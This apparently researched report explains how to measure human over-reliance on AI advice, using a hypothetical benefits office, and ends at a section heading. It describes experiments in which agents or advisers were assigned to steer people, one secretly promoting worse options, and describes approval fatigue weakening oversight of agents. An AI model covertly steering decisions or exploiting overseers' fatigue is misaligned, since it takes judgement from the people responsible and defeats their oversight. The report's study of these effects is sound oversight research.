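Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *Unequal Uncertainty*, examine what a deployer should do with uncertain predictions under UK law, using hypothetical cases in lending and criminal sentencing. They measure uncertainty by entropy, which for a yes-or-no prediction with probability p is

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

Entropy is 0 when the model is certain and 1 when p is 0.5. In the benefits office, it is about 0.29 for claims at 95% confidence and 0.72 for claims at 80%, so a threshold of 0.5 would pick out the same 200 claims as before.

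The deployer can then hide the uncertain prediction and leave the decision to a person, which Sargeant and colleagues call selective abstention. Or it can show the prediction with a yellow warning flag, which they call selective friction. They argue that under abstention, people from under-represented groups would more often wait longer and get a decision that depended on which official handled their case, while others received quicker and more consistent decisions. Under the Equality Act 2010, a neutral rule with that effect can be unlawful indirect discrimination unless the deployer can justify it. They think abstention would be hard to justify because the deployer could instead recalibrate the model, set different thresholds for different groups or use a flag.

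Sargeant and colleagues accept that a decision by an attentive person might be a benefit, depending on how good unaided judgement is, but they doubt that such judgement is reliably better. They cite Angelova, Dobbie and Yang's 2023 study of judges' bail decisions, which they take to show that most human overrides are either no better than random or favour already advantaged groups.

The same evidence counts against flagging uncertain predictions, the option Sargeant and colleagues prefer. A lender who sees that a prediction of repayment is uncertain may treat the flag as a reason to refuse the applicant. If that happens more often to applicants from one group, the flag harms the people it was supposed to protect. Sargeant and colleagues recognise this risk and claim only that flags are legally preferable, because it is still unknown whether flags improve decisions. They recommend recording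 the model's uncertainty, whether a flag appeared, and whether and why the person agreed with the prediction. The benefits office could use those records and a set of reference answers to check whether flags lead reviewers to refuse eligible recent arrivals more often than other eligible claimants.

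## How is over-reliance measured?

To measure over-reliance, the benefits office has to know what the reviewer thought of a claim before seeing the AI's advice. Finding the wrong decisions in a sample of claims doesn't show how many came from over-reliance, because a reviewer who approved wrong advice may have abandoned a correct view, or may have misread the file and would have made the same mistake without the AI.

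### Three answers for each claim

Researchers usually record a person's first answer, then show the AI's advice, then record the final answer. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 experiments, Raees and Papangelis (2026) found that 20 worked in this way. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, proposed two rates that researchers can calculate from such records, using only the cases in which the first answer and the advice differ:

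relative AI reliance = switches from a wrong first answer to right advice / cases with a wrong first answer and right advice

relative self-reliance = right first answers kept despite wrong advice / cases with a right first answer and wrong advice

Suppose a new group of reviewers in the benefits office records a first answer on all 1,000 claims. The AI is again right on 900. When the AI's advice matches their first answer, the reviewers always keep that answer.

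| First answer | AI advice | Claims | Right at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 780 | 780 |
| Wrong | Right | 120 | 90 |
| Right | Wrong | 60 | 24 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 40 | 0 |
| Total | | 1,000 | 894 |

Relative AI reliance is 90/120, or 0.75, and relative self-reliance is 24/60, or 0.40. Following the advice corrected 90 wrong first answers and made 36 correct ones wrong, so accuracy rose from 84% to 89.4%. An office that compared only accuracy before and after the advice would see an improvement and miss the 36 claimants who lost a correct decision. Accepting all the advice would have raised accuracy slightly more, to 90%.

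A perfect reviewer would score 1 on both rates. Someone who always follows the AI scores 1 on the first and 0 on the second, and someone who ignores it scores 0 and 1. The rates also show whether reviewers can tell good advice from bad. These reviewers switched in 75% of disagreements when the AI was right and in 60% when it was wrong. If they had switched equally often either way, the two rates would add up to 1. They add up to 1.15 (0.75 + 0.40), so the reviewers had some ability to tell the difference, but not much.

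Reporting only one of the rates can make a worse system look better. In *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, von Felten, Schöning and colleagues (2025) asked 46 members of the public to decide whether fictitious patients had a cold, influenza or dengue fever. Participants used two AI systems, one trained on balanced data and one mostly on dengue cases. The researchers selected cases so that each system's advice was right half the time. With the dengue-heavy system, average relative self-reliance was higher (0.75 against 0.58), but relative AI reliance was much lower (0.12 against 0.55). A deployer who tracked only over-reliance would have preferred the biased system, although people rejected most of its useful advice.

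An average over right and wrong advice can also mislead. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding explanations to AI advice raised the overall share of appropriate responses by 2.1 or 3.8 percentage points, depending on the format of the advice. But when the advice was wrong, people correctly overrode it 37.7% of the time with explanations and 40.0% without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The study found no measurable sign that explanations helped people tell right advice from wrong.

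### When the first answer and the advice agree

The reviewer's first answer matched the AI's advice on 820 of the 1,000 claims. Von Felten and colleagues point out that such cases don't show whether a person relied on the AI. A reviewer who keeps the answer may have been sure of it already, or may have been about to check a payslip and stopped because the AI agreed.

That matters most for the 40 claims on which both were wrong. The two rates leave them out, but the claimants still get the wrong decision. Raees and Papangelis found that researchers disagree on what to call such cases. Ten of the 22 studies used a traditional definition, which counts any acceptance of wrong advice as over-reliance. Another ten used Schemmer and colleagues' approach, which leaves these cases unclassified. The remaining two focused on whether the technology's influence was beneficial or harmful, so the 40 claims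 would count as "detrimental reliance".

For the benefits office, the traditional count measures how many AI errors get through review, and the narrower count measures how often the advice made a reviewer's answer worse. The catch rate corresponds to the traditional count. The reviewers corrected 24 of the AI's 100 errors, a catch rate of 24%, although their relative self-reliance was 40%. They would need different help with the two groups of missed errors. In 36 claims, reviewers gave up correct answers, and the office could look for the reasons. In the other 40, they didn't know the right answer to begin with, so the office may have to teach the rule or improve the file.

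### Changing the denominator

Over-reliance in the same 1,000 claims can look negligible or alarming:

| What the office counts | Out of | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| 36 right first answers that the advice spoiled | All 1,000 claims | 3.6% |
| The same 36 | 840 claims with a right first answer | 4.3% |
| The same 36 | 60 claims with a right first answer and wrong advice | 60% |
| 76 wrong recommendations that reviewers accepted | 100 claims with wrong advice | 76% |

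All four figures are correct. The first two are low mainly because the AI is usually right, so reviewers have few chances to be misled. They measure how much harm over-reliance does across the caseload, but they are little help in judging how reviewers behave when the AI makes a mistake.

Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) ran two quiz tournaments with 23 experienced players for *AI, Take the Wheel*. For each bonus question, a team agreed on an answer, saw suggestions from two AI teammates with explanations and confidence scores, then gave a final answer. Over 1,440 such decisions, accuracy rose from 42.8% to 81.7%. They report that AI misled teams in 1.7% of cases and that teams missed its help in 3.9%, and conclude that under-reliance was the bigger problem.

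The 1.7% means that teams gave up a right first answer in 11 of 666 cases. The study's breakdown implies that both AIs' suggestions matched the right answer in at least 359 of those cases, so teams had no wrong suggestion to follow. In 62 cases neither AI's suggestion matched it, and teams gave up the right answer in 8 of them, or 12.9%.

The 3.9% also covers a broad set of cases, all 998 in which the team was wrong and help was available. The team did not take the help in 1.1% of the 820 cases where it was unsure of its first answer, compared with 16.9% of the 178 where it was confident.

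If we count only cases where neither AI agreed with the first answer, teams were misled in 12.9% and missed help in 2.0%, which reverses the researchers' ranking. Eight cases are too few to settle which ranking is right. The denominators of 998 and 666 also add up to more than the 1,440 decisions reported, so the exact rates are doubtful. Anyone who publishes a reliance rate should also publish the two counts used to calculate it.

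The tournament also gives some evidence about how an AI's agreement affects people. In 31 cases, one AI gave the same wrong answer as the team while the other gave the right one. Teams missed the right answer in 64.5% of these cases. The researchers attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that supports existing beliefs. But these questions may also have been unusually hard. Because the study didn't randomise agreement, it can't separate the two explanations.

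### Doctors and a failing AI

The AI's accuracy stays the same in the benefits office example, but reviewers also need to notice when a system that used to work has stopped working. *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026) tested this ability in a randomised experiment with 48 doctors and final-year medical students.

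Each participant classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal, with an AI recommendation for each. The researchers told participants that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation, but had edited its recommendations so that 90% were correct in the first block of ten recordings, 60% in the second, 50% in the third and none in the fourth. In the last block, they also paired each sound with a picture of a different recording, as an extra clue that something was wrong.

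Half the participants saw the recommendation before they heard the recording. The other half had to listen first, give their own answer and rate their confidence. They then saw the recommendation and could change their answer. This step is a form of cognitive forcing, which makes people think about a case before the AI can influence them. The researchers expected it to help people catch errors.

Average accuracy fell from 81.45% in the first block to 58.33% in the last. There were only two possible answers and every recommendation in the last block was wrong, which means participants accepted about 42% of those recommendations. Anyone who realized the advice was always wrong could have scored 100% by reversing it.

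Schlicker and colleagues suggest two ways to define successful oversight: people with AI should do better than the AI alone, or at least no worse than people alone. Participants missed the first standard in the first block, when the AI was working well and accepting all its advice would have scored 90%. In the other three blocks they beat the AI but missed the second standard, doing worse than the first-judgement group had done before seeing the advice. That group's unaided accuracy held steady throughout, so the recordings had not become harder.

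Few participants realised that the AI was failing, although they rejected many of its recommendations. After the experiment, only 12.5% (6 of 48) reported a decline in its reliability without prompting, and 37.5% did so when the researchers asked directly about changes in the system. An office that relies on its reviewers to report a malfunction may therefore not learn of it for a long time, even if they are correcting some of the errors.

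These results come from a small laboratory study. Of the participants, 37.5% were students, 39.6% resident doctors and only 22.9% experienced doctors, though experience made no measurable difference. The participants had no patient to examine and no other clinical information. The AI failed far faster and more completely than most real systems would. Because the blocks always came in the same order, tiredness may have contributed to the decline, and the mismatched pictures make the last block hard to interpret. But doctors at work have competing demands and less time, which could make failures harder to notice.

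### Does giving a first answer protect people?

In the heart-sound experiment, asking people for a judgement before showing them the recommendation didn't improve accuracy overall. In the last block, people who gave a first judgement were 52.08% accurate, compared with 64.58% for those who saw the recommendation first. With 24 people in each group and only ten recordings per block, this is weak evidence that the step does harm, but it doesn't support the idea that giving a first answer makes people stick to it.

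Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that people doubted themselves before they doubted the AI. The first-judgement group lost confidence in their unaided answers over the session, although those answers stayed as accurate as before. Someone who repeatedly disagrees with a supposedly 96% accurate system may conclude that their own hearing is at fault.

Earlier evidence was more encouraging. Raees and Papangelis list cognitive forcing among the methods that improved appropriate reliance, citing a 2021 study by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos. A newer and much larger study also suggests that it matters whether people see the AI's suggestion before or after judging for themselves. Xu and colleagues studied nearly 800 people who used an AI tool to diagnose skin conditions, according to *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Columbia University's biomedical informatics department.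 Both lay people and doctors deferred more when they saw the suggestion first, and the doctors deferred particularly strongly when it came with an explanation.

Both findings could be true. A first judgement may help people who are confident in it but do little for people who have lost confidence after working with a failing AI. The tasks also differed, with participants judging sounds in one study and images in the other. A benefits office can't tell from either study how its caseworkers would respond, but it could find out by randomly assigning claims to the two procedures and comparing final accuracy on the claims the AI got wrong.

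It would need that comparison anyway, because asking for a first answer changes the work being measured. If reviewers normally see the advice straight away, the 0.40 from a first-answer study may not describe their daily behaviour. The first answer isn't always independent of the AI either. In von Felten and colleagues' experiment, people who used the dengue-heavy system became more likely to choose dengue as the session went on, even in their first answers, before they saw the advice on a case. They had begun to adopt the AI's bias, so treating those answers as unaided judgement would underestimate the AI's influence.

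### Why a trust questionnaire isn't enough

Asking reviewers how far they trust the AI is much easier than collecting first answers, final answers and reference answers, but it measures an attitude rather than what reviewers do. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) notes that people may also rely on a system to save time or reduce their workload. A caseworker with forty files may accept advice they don't trust, as some of the Robodebt staff may have done.

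In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, people who reported relying more on the AI tended to follow its advice more often. The correlation was 0.425, so their reports explained only about 18% of the variation in how often they agreed with the advice. Even a perfect correlation wouldn't have shown whether the advice they followed was right or wrong.

The heart-sound experiment shows how slowly trust can fall when an AI gets worse. Participants rated the statement "I trust the system" from 1 to 5 after every fifth recording. As the AI's accuracy fell from 90% in the first block to 0% in the last, the average rating fell from 3.40 to 3.03, still about the neutral midpoint. A hospital that surveyed its doctors would have seen a slight dip in trust and had little reason to switch the system off.

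A questionnaire can still help explain behaviour. If reviewers accept wrong advice but report that they distrust the AI, the office should look at workload, targets and fear of blame before it pays for training on the AI's limitations.

### Trials with deliberately flawed advice

A good AI rarely makes mistakes, so researchers often insert some into test cases to find out quickly how people respond. Doing this among live claims requires safeguards to keep the mistakes from affecting claimants. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 randomised trial in Pakistan with 44 doctors, who had all completed 20 hours of AI training, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. The researchers deliberately put errors into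 three of the six recommendations for half the doctors.

Three doctors scored the diagnoses and the reasoning behind them without knowing which participants had received flawed recommendations. The average score was 84.9% for participants given error-free recommendations and 73.3% for those given flawed ones. After adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). For the participants' top choice of diagnosis, it was 18.3 points. Using the AI was voluntary, and about 70% of participants in both groups consulted it, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. Training and voluntary use therefore didn't prevent flawed recommendations from lowering scores.

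The 14 points aren't a pure measure of over-reliance, however, because the trial compared flawed advice with good advice and had no group working without AI. Consider reviewers who would get 60 of 100 claims right alone, at the two rates given earlier for the benefits office. If the advice were wrong on every claim, they would keep 40% of their 60 right answers, or 24. If it were right on every claim, they would keep all 60 and correct 75% of the other 40, for a total of 90. The gap between good and bad advice is 66 claims, but only 36 of these are right answers that bad advice spoiled. The other 30 are wrong answers that good advice would have corrected. A third group working without AI would let researchers separate the two effects.

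Experience may offer some protection against over-reliance. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct to build trust in the system, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. In Xu and colleagues' skin study, doctors' accuracy held steady even when the AI gave bad advice with a convincing explanation, while medical students deferred to it more. For lay people, Columbia DBMI reports that explanations improved accuracy by about 13% when the AI was right and reduced it by about 21% when it was wrong.

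These results are hard to combine into one estimate of how much experts over-rely on AI. The very experienced mammogram readers still lost more than a third of their accuracy, and the heart-sound study found no effect of experience. A deployer should therefore test its own staff rather than rely on published averages, especially since 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed used lay people or crowd workers, and about a third used simulated AI.

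*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) used the same design to test a remedy. The study gave 72 AI-trained doctors six cases with optional recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, and three of the recommendations contained deliberate, clinically significant errors. Half the doctors also saw the model's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a traffic light, averaged from the ratings of three different language models. These doctors scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others (confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

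The traffic light gave doctors new information about which recommendations were likely to be wrong, so they may have scored higher without becoming any better at spotting errors. The effect would then depend on how well the other models detected the mistakes. Those models may detect deliberate errors more easily than a system's own errors, which similar models might share. The trial also tested the benchmark figure and the traffic light together, so it can't show whether either would work alone.

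### Amounts and written advice

The two rates work best when the AI gives one answer that people can accept or reject. If the benefits office's AI also suggested a weekly payment, a reviewer could move part of the way towards it. Researchers measure this with the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) / (AI's answer − first answer)

A reviewer who first sets the payment at £100, sees the AI suggest £140 and settles on £130 has moved £30 of the £40 towards the suggestion, which is a weight of advice of 0.75. This measures how much the AI influenced the reviewer, but the office also needs to know the correct payment to judge whether that influence helped. If the claimant was entitled to £110, the advice turned an underpayment of £10 into an overpayment of £20. If the claimant was entitled to £140, the reviewer moved in the right direction but stopped £10 short.

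Over-reliance is harder to measure in conversations with a chatbot. Ibrahim and colleagues explain that a person may ask several questions, accept one argument, reject another and end up with a decision the AI never recommended. The AI's framing of the problem may also have shaped the first answer. They propose tracking influence over the whole conversation, comparing drafts before and after AI help, and recording whether people check sources. For a decision letter, the benefits office could mark each checkable statement separately. A reviewer who corrects the payment but leaves in a false statement about appeal rights would then count as over-relying on only one part of the draft.

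Some choices in a letter, such as its tone, have no right answer. The office can measure how often reviewers defer to the AI on these choices, but it can't call the deference over-reliance until it decides what a good result would be.

### Losing skill over time

The measures so far show how people respond to advice when they receive it, but people who rely on AI for months or years may also lose the ability to do the work without it. Ibrahim and colleagues distinguish over-reliance, a failure of judgement in a particular case, from overdependence, a lasting habit of letting the AI replace one's own judgement. Either can occur without the other. A reviewer who accepted only correct advice for two years would never have over-relied on the AI, but could still forget how to apply the rules.

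To measure skill loss, a deployer has to observe how well people perform without the AI. A 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues did this for colonoscopy at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find polyps. In examinations without AI, doctors found at least one adenoma (a growth that can become cancerous) in 28.4% of patients before its introduction and 22.4% afterwards. Schlicker and colleagues cite the study when they warn that long reliance on accurate AI may erode diagnostic skill.

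The study was observational, so something other than AI use could explain the fall in detection. Doctors might have used AI for the patients they thought most likely to have adenomas, leaving fewer to find in the examinations without it. A heavier workload could also have lowered detection. A fall of six percentage points is large enough to take seriously, but to show that AI caused it, researchers would need to compare these doctors with similar ones who had not used AI over the same period.

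The two reliance rates can stay the same while reviewers lose skill. When the benefits office began, its reviewers' first answers were right on 60 of the 100 claims with wrong advice, and they kept the right answer on 24 of those 60. Suppose that after two years their first answers were right on only 40, and they kept the right answer on 16. Relative self-reliance would still be 0.40, but reviewers would catch 16 errors instead of 24. The office would notice the decline only if it also tracked the accuracy of first answers.

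If caseworkers' unaided accuracy fell from 84% to 78%, the office would need about 670 randomly chosen claims before the change and another 670 after it to have an 80% chance of detecting the fall. Claims may also get harder over time, so it would help to give some of the same claims to caseworkers who don't use the AI.

Schlicker and colleagues suggest that requiring a first answer might preserve skills even when it doesn't improve decisions, although it takes longer. An office that already collects first answers from a random share of its claims could use them to track skill. But reviewers who know advice is coming may put less effort into a first answer than into a final one, so the office should also have them decide some claims without AI advice.

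## What can oversight measure when reviewers cannot tell whether the AI is right?

The catch rate and the reliance rates all need a reference answer, which the benefits office has so far got from a panel of experts. But a panel can't always supply one. Some questions, such as what "regularly" means in a rule about fitness for work, have several defensible answers. On others, the AI finds the correct answer more often than its reviewers do, so a panel of similar reviewers would mark many correct outputs as errors.

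When several answers are defensible, the office can measure how much the AI influences which one people choose. When the AI is more accurate than the reviewers, the office can look for reference answers that don't depend on them and test whether review adds anything.

### Measuring deference with a coin flip

In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin (2026) asked 50 practitioners of causal inference, the statistics of cause and effect, to analyse data for a fictional farming cooperative. Each worked for about an hour with Claude Code, Anthropic's AI agent for writing and running programs. The cooperative subsidised an advisory service for its members and wanted to know whether to extend the service to all farms or stop it. Its board had set a threshold of about a 3% to 4% gain in productivity.

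To estimate the gain, the analysts had to make four decisions, which Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, sets out:

- whether to measure crop yield per hectare or per unit of operating cost
- whether to compare changes over time between farms (a method called difference-in-differences) or compare their levels with statistical adjustments
- whether to estimate the effect on enrolled farms or on the full membership
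- whether to count every farm equally or give more weight to farms that produce more

A competent analyst could defend either option each time. But each choice could move the estimate by several percentage points, according to the Chinese outlet 新智元 in *现实版“思想钢印”* (2026).

A coin flip set which option the agent would favour for each decision and for the final recommendation. The agent had hidden instructions to argue honestly, not alter the data, and change its position if the data clearly supported the other option. The analysts didn't know about the coin flips. They chose the agent's option 86% of the time on the four analytical decisions.

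The coin makes a reference answer unnecessary. Suppose 80% of analysts would choose yield per hectare whatever the agent argued. The coin favours that option half the time, which produces a match in 0.5 × 0.80 = 40% of cases. It favours the other option the rest of the time, which adds 0.5 × 0.20 = 10%. The total is 50%, and it would still be 50% if the two options were equally popular or if everyone preferred the same one. A rate well above 50% must therefore come from the agent's influence. The size of that influence is

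effect of the lean = share choosing option A when the agent favours A − share choosing A when it favours B

With a match rate of 86%, the effect is 0.86 − 0.14 = 0.72, or 72 percentage points, the figure Herdağdelen and colleagues report. So at least 72% of the decisions would have gone the other way if the coin had landed differently.

The benefits office could copy this design with 100 files whose outcome depends on how the word "regularly" is read. The files should be closed ones, so that the random assignment doesn't affect any claimant's income. The AI would argue for a generous reading in 50 files chosen at random and for a strict reading in the other 50. If reviewers granted 40 of the first group and 15 of the second, the effect of the AI's argument would be 50 percentage points (80% − 30%). The office would then know that the AI was largely deciding how to read the rule, a decision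 that belongs to whoever has authority over it, but wouldn't know which reading was better.

This deference isn't over-reliance, because none of the options was wrong. To test for over-reliance, researchers can build in a better option. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes an experiment by Sabour, Liu and colleagues in which 233 people consulted AI advisers about financial or emotional decisions. Each decision had four options, one of them designed to be the best. Two advisers that secretly promoted a worse option shifted preferences towards it by up to 38 percentage points in the financial scenarios. Most people still called these advisers helpful (86.8% for one and 78.9% for the other, compared with 97.5% for a neutral adviser), so a satisfaction survey would have missed most of the problem.

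### What the analysts' explanations left out

After the task, Herdağdelen and colleagues asked the analysts to justify their choices. Of the 50, 77% repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. More than half rated the final recommendation as more their own than the agent's. They recalled most of their decisions accurately, so they hadn't forgotten what they did.

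This weakens the evidence from reviewers' written reasons, which is some of the easier evidence for the office to collect. Written reasons can show why a reviewer disagreed with the AI, but a sensible reason for agreeing may have come from the AI itself. Turner reaches a similar conclusion about asking people how much they relied on AI.

The 15% doesn't prove that the analysts were unaware of the influence, because someone convinced by a good argument will naturally repeat it without naming its source. Herdağdelen and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether people were persuaded or just went along.

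Many analysts probably had no view for the agent to overturn. KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German article on the trial, reports that the agent stated its preference first on 77% of decisions. On 39%, the analyst neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. But when analysts had already taken a side and the agent disagreed, 60% switched. Compared with agreement, the agent's disagreement raised the chance of switching by 53 percentage points.

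Experience, education, self-rated skill and trust in AI didn't reliably reduce the effect, according to IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), a Chinese news report. The trial had only 50 participants, so it could easily have missed a moderate difference between groups. Still, the result gives the office a reason not to assume that its senior caseworkers are unaffected.

### From the small decisions to the recommendation

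The effect on the final recommendation was less clear. When a coin flip assigned the agent to favour a policy, analysts were 17 percentage points more likely to recommend it, but the result was not statistically significant (p = 0.069). Taken alone, this might suggest that people defer on technical details but decide the conclusion themselves.

The four earlier decisions could still determine the conclusion, because they produced the estimate that analysts compared with the board's threshold. The agent's assigned preferences on those four decisions predicted 82% of the recommendations to extend or discontinue the service, while always guessing the more common recommendation would have been right 61% of the time. This analysis was exploratory and the sample was small, so it needs repeating on new participants. But it identifies a weakness in any review process that asks a person to approve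 only the end result. For example, a caseworker could be free to decide whether a claimant's income is below the limit, but the AI could already have affected the answer by deciding what counts as income.

The researchers registered their analysis plan after the first 17 participants had started. Registration is meant to stop researchers from choosing an analysis that suits the results, and registering late weakens that safeguard. The delay is very unlikely to explain the 72-point effect, but it is one more reason to be careful with the borderline result for the recommendation.

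Analysts who deferred to the agent may also have done better work. Of the 61 analysts in the study, 11 chose not to use AI. Serious flaws in method or code appeared in 55% of the analyses done without AI (about 6 of 11) and 6% of those done with it (about 3 of 50). The median time was 90 minutes without AI and 65 with it. Because the analysts chose whether to use AI, the 11 may have differed from the rest in skill or effort, so it is impossible to tell how much of the gap the agent caused. If it did cause some of the gap, an office that counted only errors would see a clear improvement but not notice who was making the judgement calls.

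The trial probably overstates how hard an ordinary agent pushes, because the researchers told theirs to take a side. The trial also used one task with synthetic data, and its analysts knew the methods but were new to farming. Still, an agent without those instructions isn't neutral. KIberblick reports that such an agent chose the same five options in 91% of runs.

A shared default can also distort measures of inter-rater agreement. Suppose two analysts each follow the same default 86% of the time, independently of each other. They will agree in 0.86² + 0.14² = 76% of cases, even if people working without AI would split evenly on the question and agree only half the time. An office could mistake this agreement for a shared professional standard, so it should measure agreement among experts working without the AI.

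Herdağdelen and colleagues suggest that agents could present the best case for each option, or ask for the person's view first. The coin-flip design would test either remedy well, because an effective one should bring the 72 points closer to zero.

### When the AI is more accurate than its reviewer

When a question has a correct answer that the AI usually finds, low deference is no longer a good sign. If the reviewer and the AI disagree on a yes-or-no claim, one of them must be right, and it will more often be the AI. But reviewers may still be better on some cases, and two experiments tested whether they could improve results by concentrating on cases where the AI was unsure.

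*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) compared how well crowd workers and an AI system that searched the web judged the accuracy of 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's Gemini models. The researchers scored both against labels from high-quality human raters. The AI was right on 87.7% of the sentences. Individual crowd workers averaged 75.1%, and the majority vote of several workers was right on 80.6%.

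Jain and colleagues ran the AI 50 times on each sentence and measured its confidence as the share of valid runs that gave its most common verdict. On the 280 sentences where confidence was 0.62 or lower, the AI was right 60.5% of the time and the human majority vote was right 71.3% of the time. Using people's verdicts for those 280 sentences and the AI's for the rest gave 89.3% accuracy overall. They chose the threshold from those that did best on the same sentences, which inflates the result slightly, but a range of other thresholds also beat the AI alone.

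They then tried ten forms of AI assistance, varying whether people saw search results, selected quotations, the AI's reasoning, its verdict and its confidence. Showing explanations, verdicts and confidence made people over-rely on the AI, which is especially harmful on sentences where it is less accurate than they are. Showing only the search results and quotations helped when the AI was right and didn't hurt when it was wrong. With this aid, overall accuracy reached 91.3%. If the AI's verdicts on the other sentences stayed the same, people must have been right on about 85% of the 280.

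A likely explanation is that people could use the AI's skill at searching without adopting its judgement. The benefits office could do the same by showing a reviewer the payslip and the paragraph of the rules that the AI found, while hiding its recommendation.

As the raters improved with practice, evidence alone stopped helping, and the forms of assistance that steered them most became harmful. An office that tested an aid on new reviewers could therefore be wrong about its effect a few months later.

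*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* tested similar ideas on a wider range of questions, from long reading passages to spotting deception by an AI. It is the study where combining human and AI answers beat the AI alone by only 0.4 percentage points. The majority human answer outscored the AI on just one of the nine question sources, by one question out of 60.

One reason for the small gain is that the AI was wrong and people were right on only 8.9% of questions. A perfect rule would have sent exactly those questions to people and raised accuracy from 68.9% to about 78%. The actual rule fell far short because the AI's confidence was similar on its right and wrong answers. Jain and colleagues had a fairly well-calibrated confidence score, which probably explains much of the difference between the two studies. A deployer who hopes people will improve on a stronger AI should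 measure, on its own cases, how often people are right where the AI is wrong and how well the AI's confidence identifies those cases.

The study also tested two aids on 191 questions where the AI was least confident. With one, people saw the AI's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. Their accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, about one question better than the AI's own 37.7%.

Most of the improvement came where it was least useful. People gained 17.4 points on questions the AI had answered correctly, and a statistically insignificant 5.3 points on questions it had got wrong. Weighting the two gains by how often the AI was right gives

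0.377 × 17.4 + 0.623 × 5.3 = 6.6 + 3.3 = 9.9 points

So about two-thirds of the gain came from questions where accepting the AI's answer would have been enough. The 5.3 points may be a real benefit that the study was too small to confirm.

The other aid split each question into parts. The AI answered every part, asked people for help with those where its confidence was below 0.8, and then combined the answers. This raised human accuracy by 25 points on long reading passages, 18 on very difficult academic questions and 10 on factual questions that required searching. Each of these figures comes from about 30 questions or fewer. Accuracy did not improve on the three deception tests. The researchers suspect that the AI divided up what a conversation was about instead of addressing whether one speaker was deceiving the other.

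Neither experiment shows whether debate would work better. In a debate, AI systems argue for opposing answers and a person judges between them. Jain and colleagues conclude from a review of earlier research that debate helps only when the debaters have information that the judge lacks. They also note that the AI critic CriticGPT outperformed individual people, but people working with it did no better than the AI alone.

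### Approving an agent's actions

In those experiments, people judged one sentence or question at a time. A single task can take an AI agent dozens of steps, such as opening files, running calculations and sending messages. A common safeguard is to make the agent ask for permission along the way.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that this safeguard wears out the people it depends on. Users see request after request and stop paying attention, which the paper calls approval fatigue. The record of the agent's actions is too long and changes too quickly to follow. Because the agent does the work, users get less practice and gradually lose the knowledge they need to spot mistakes. Mitchell and colleagues want developers to add deliberate pauses and clearer displays, and deployers to rotate overseers and protect their skills.

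This position paper doesn't measure how the catch rate changes as approvals accumulate. It relies on other research, including decades of work on automation, studies of skill loss and developers' own accounts of tedious supervision. Some of this evidence is fairly direct. In one study, experienced developers trusted an agent's plan to show what it would do and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. Each step of the argument is plausible, but the paper doesn't show that all the steps happen in the same people, or how quickly.

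Measurements of agent use show how much there is to supervise. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions. Each user instruction set off about 10 actions on average, and sometimes more than 100. An AI classifier working from transcripts attributed to users about 70% of decisions about what to do and 20% of decisions about how to do it. The coin-flip trial is a reason to treat the 70% with caution, because a person who gives an instruction may be repeating the agent's own argument.

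Handing more of the work to an AI can also make the result look better than it is. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026), 20 professionals used the same agent on a data-science test that a large US company uses in hiring. Those who delegated more completed more of the test but were also more likely to submit invalid solutions. Experts more often gave up some progress to break the task down and check the agent's output. The study didn't assign people to delegate, so less skilled participants may simply have delegated more.

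A log of approvals would show little of this. Suppose the benefits office uses an agent that takes 20 steps on each of 1,000 claims and asks for approval every time. If 100 of the 20,000 steps are wrong, a perfect reviewer approves 99.5% of requests and one who reads nothing approves 100%. The office can hardly tell them apart by approval rate, even though the first catches every error and the second catches none.

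Requiring fewer approvals might improve both the evidence and reviewers' attention. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) accepts that people cannot approve every action in a long chain, and recommends choosing which actions need a human decision by their risk, sensitivity and reversibility. For the office, one such decision would come just before the agent stops a payment. Timing is essential because a request that arrives after an irreversible action is only a notification, as *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out. The paper also recommends judging oversight by what people detect, how well they intervene, how long it takes, how much mental effort it requires and whether the task recovers.

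### Evidence that doesn't depend on the reviewer's judgement

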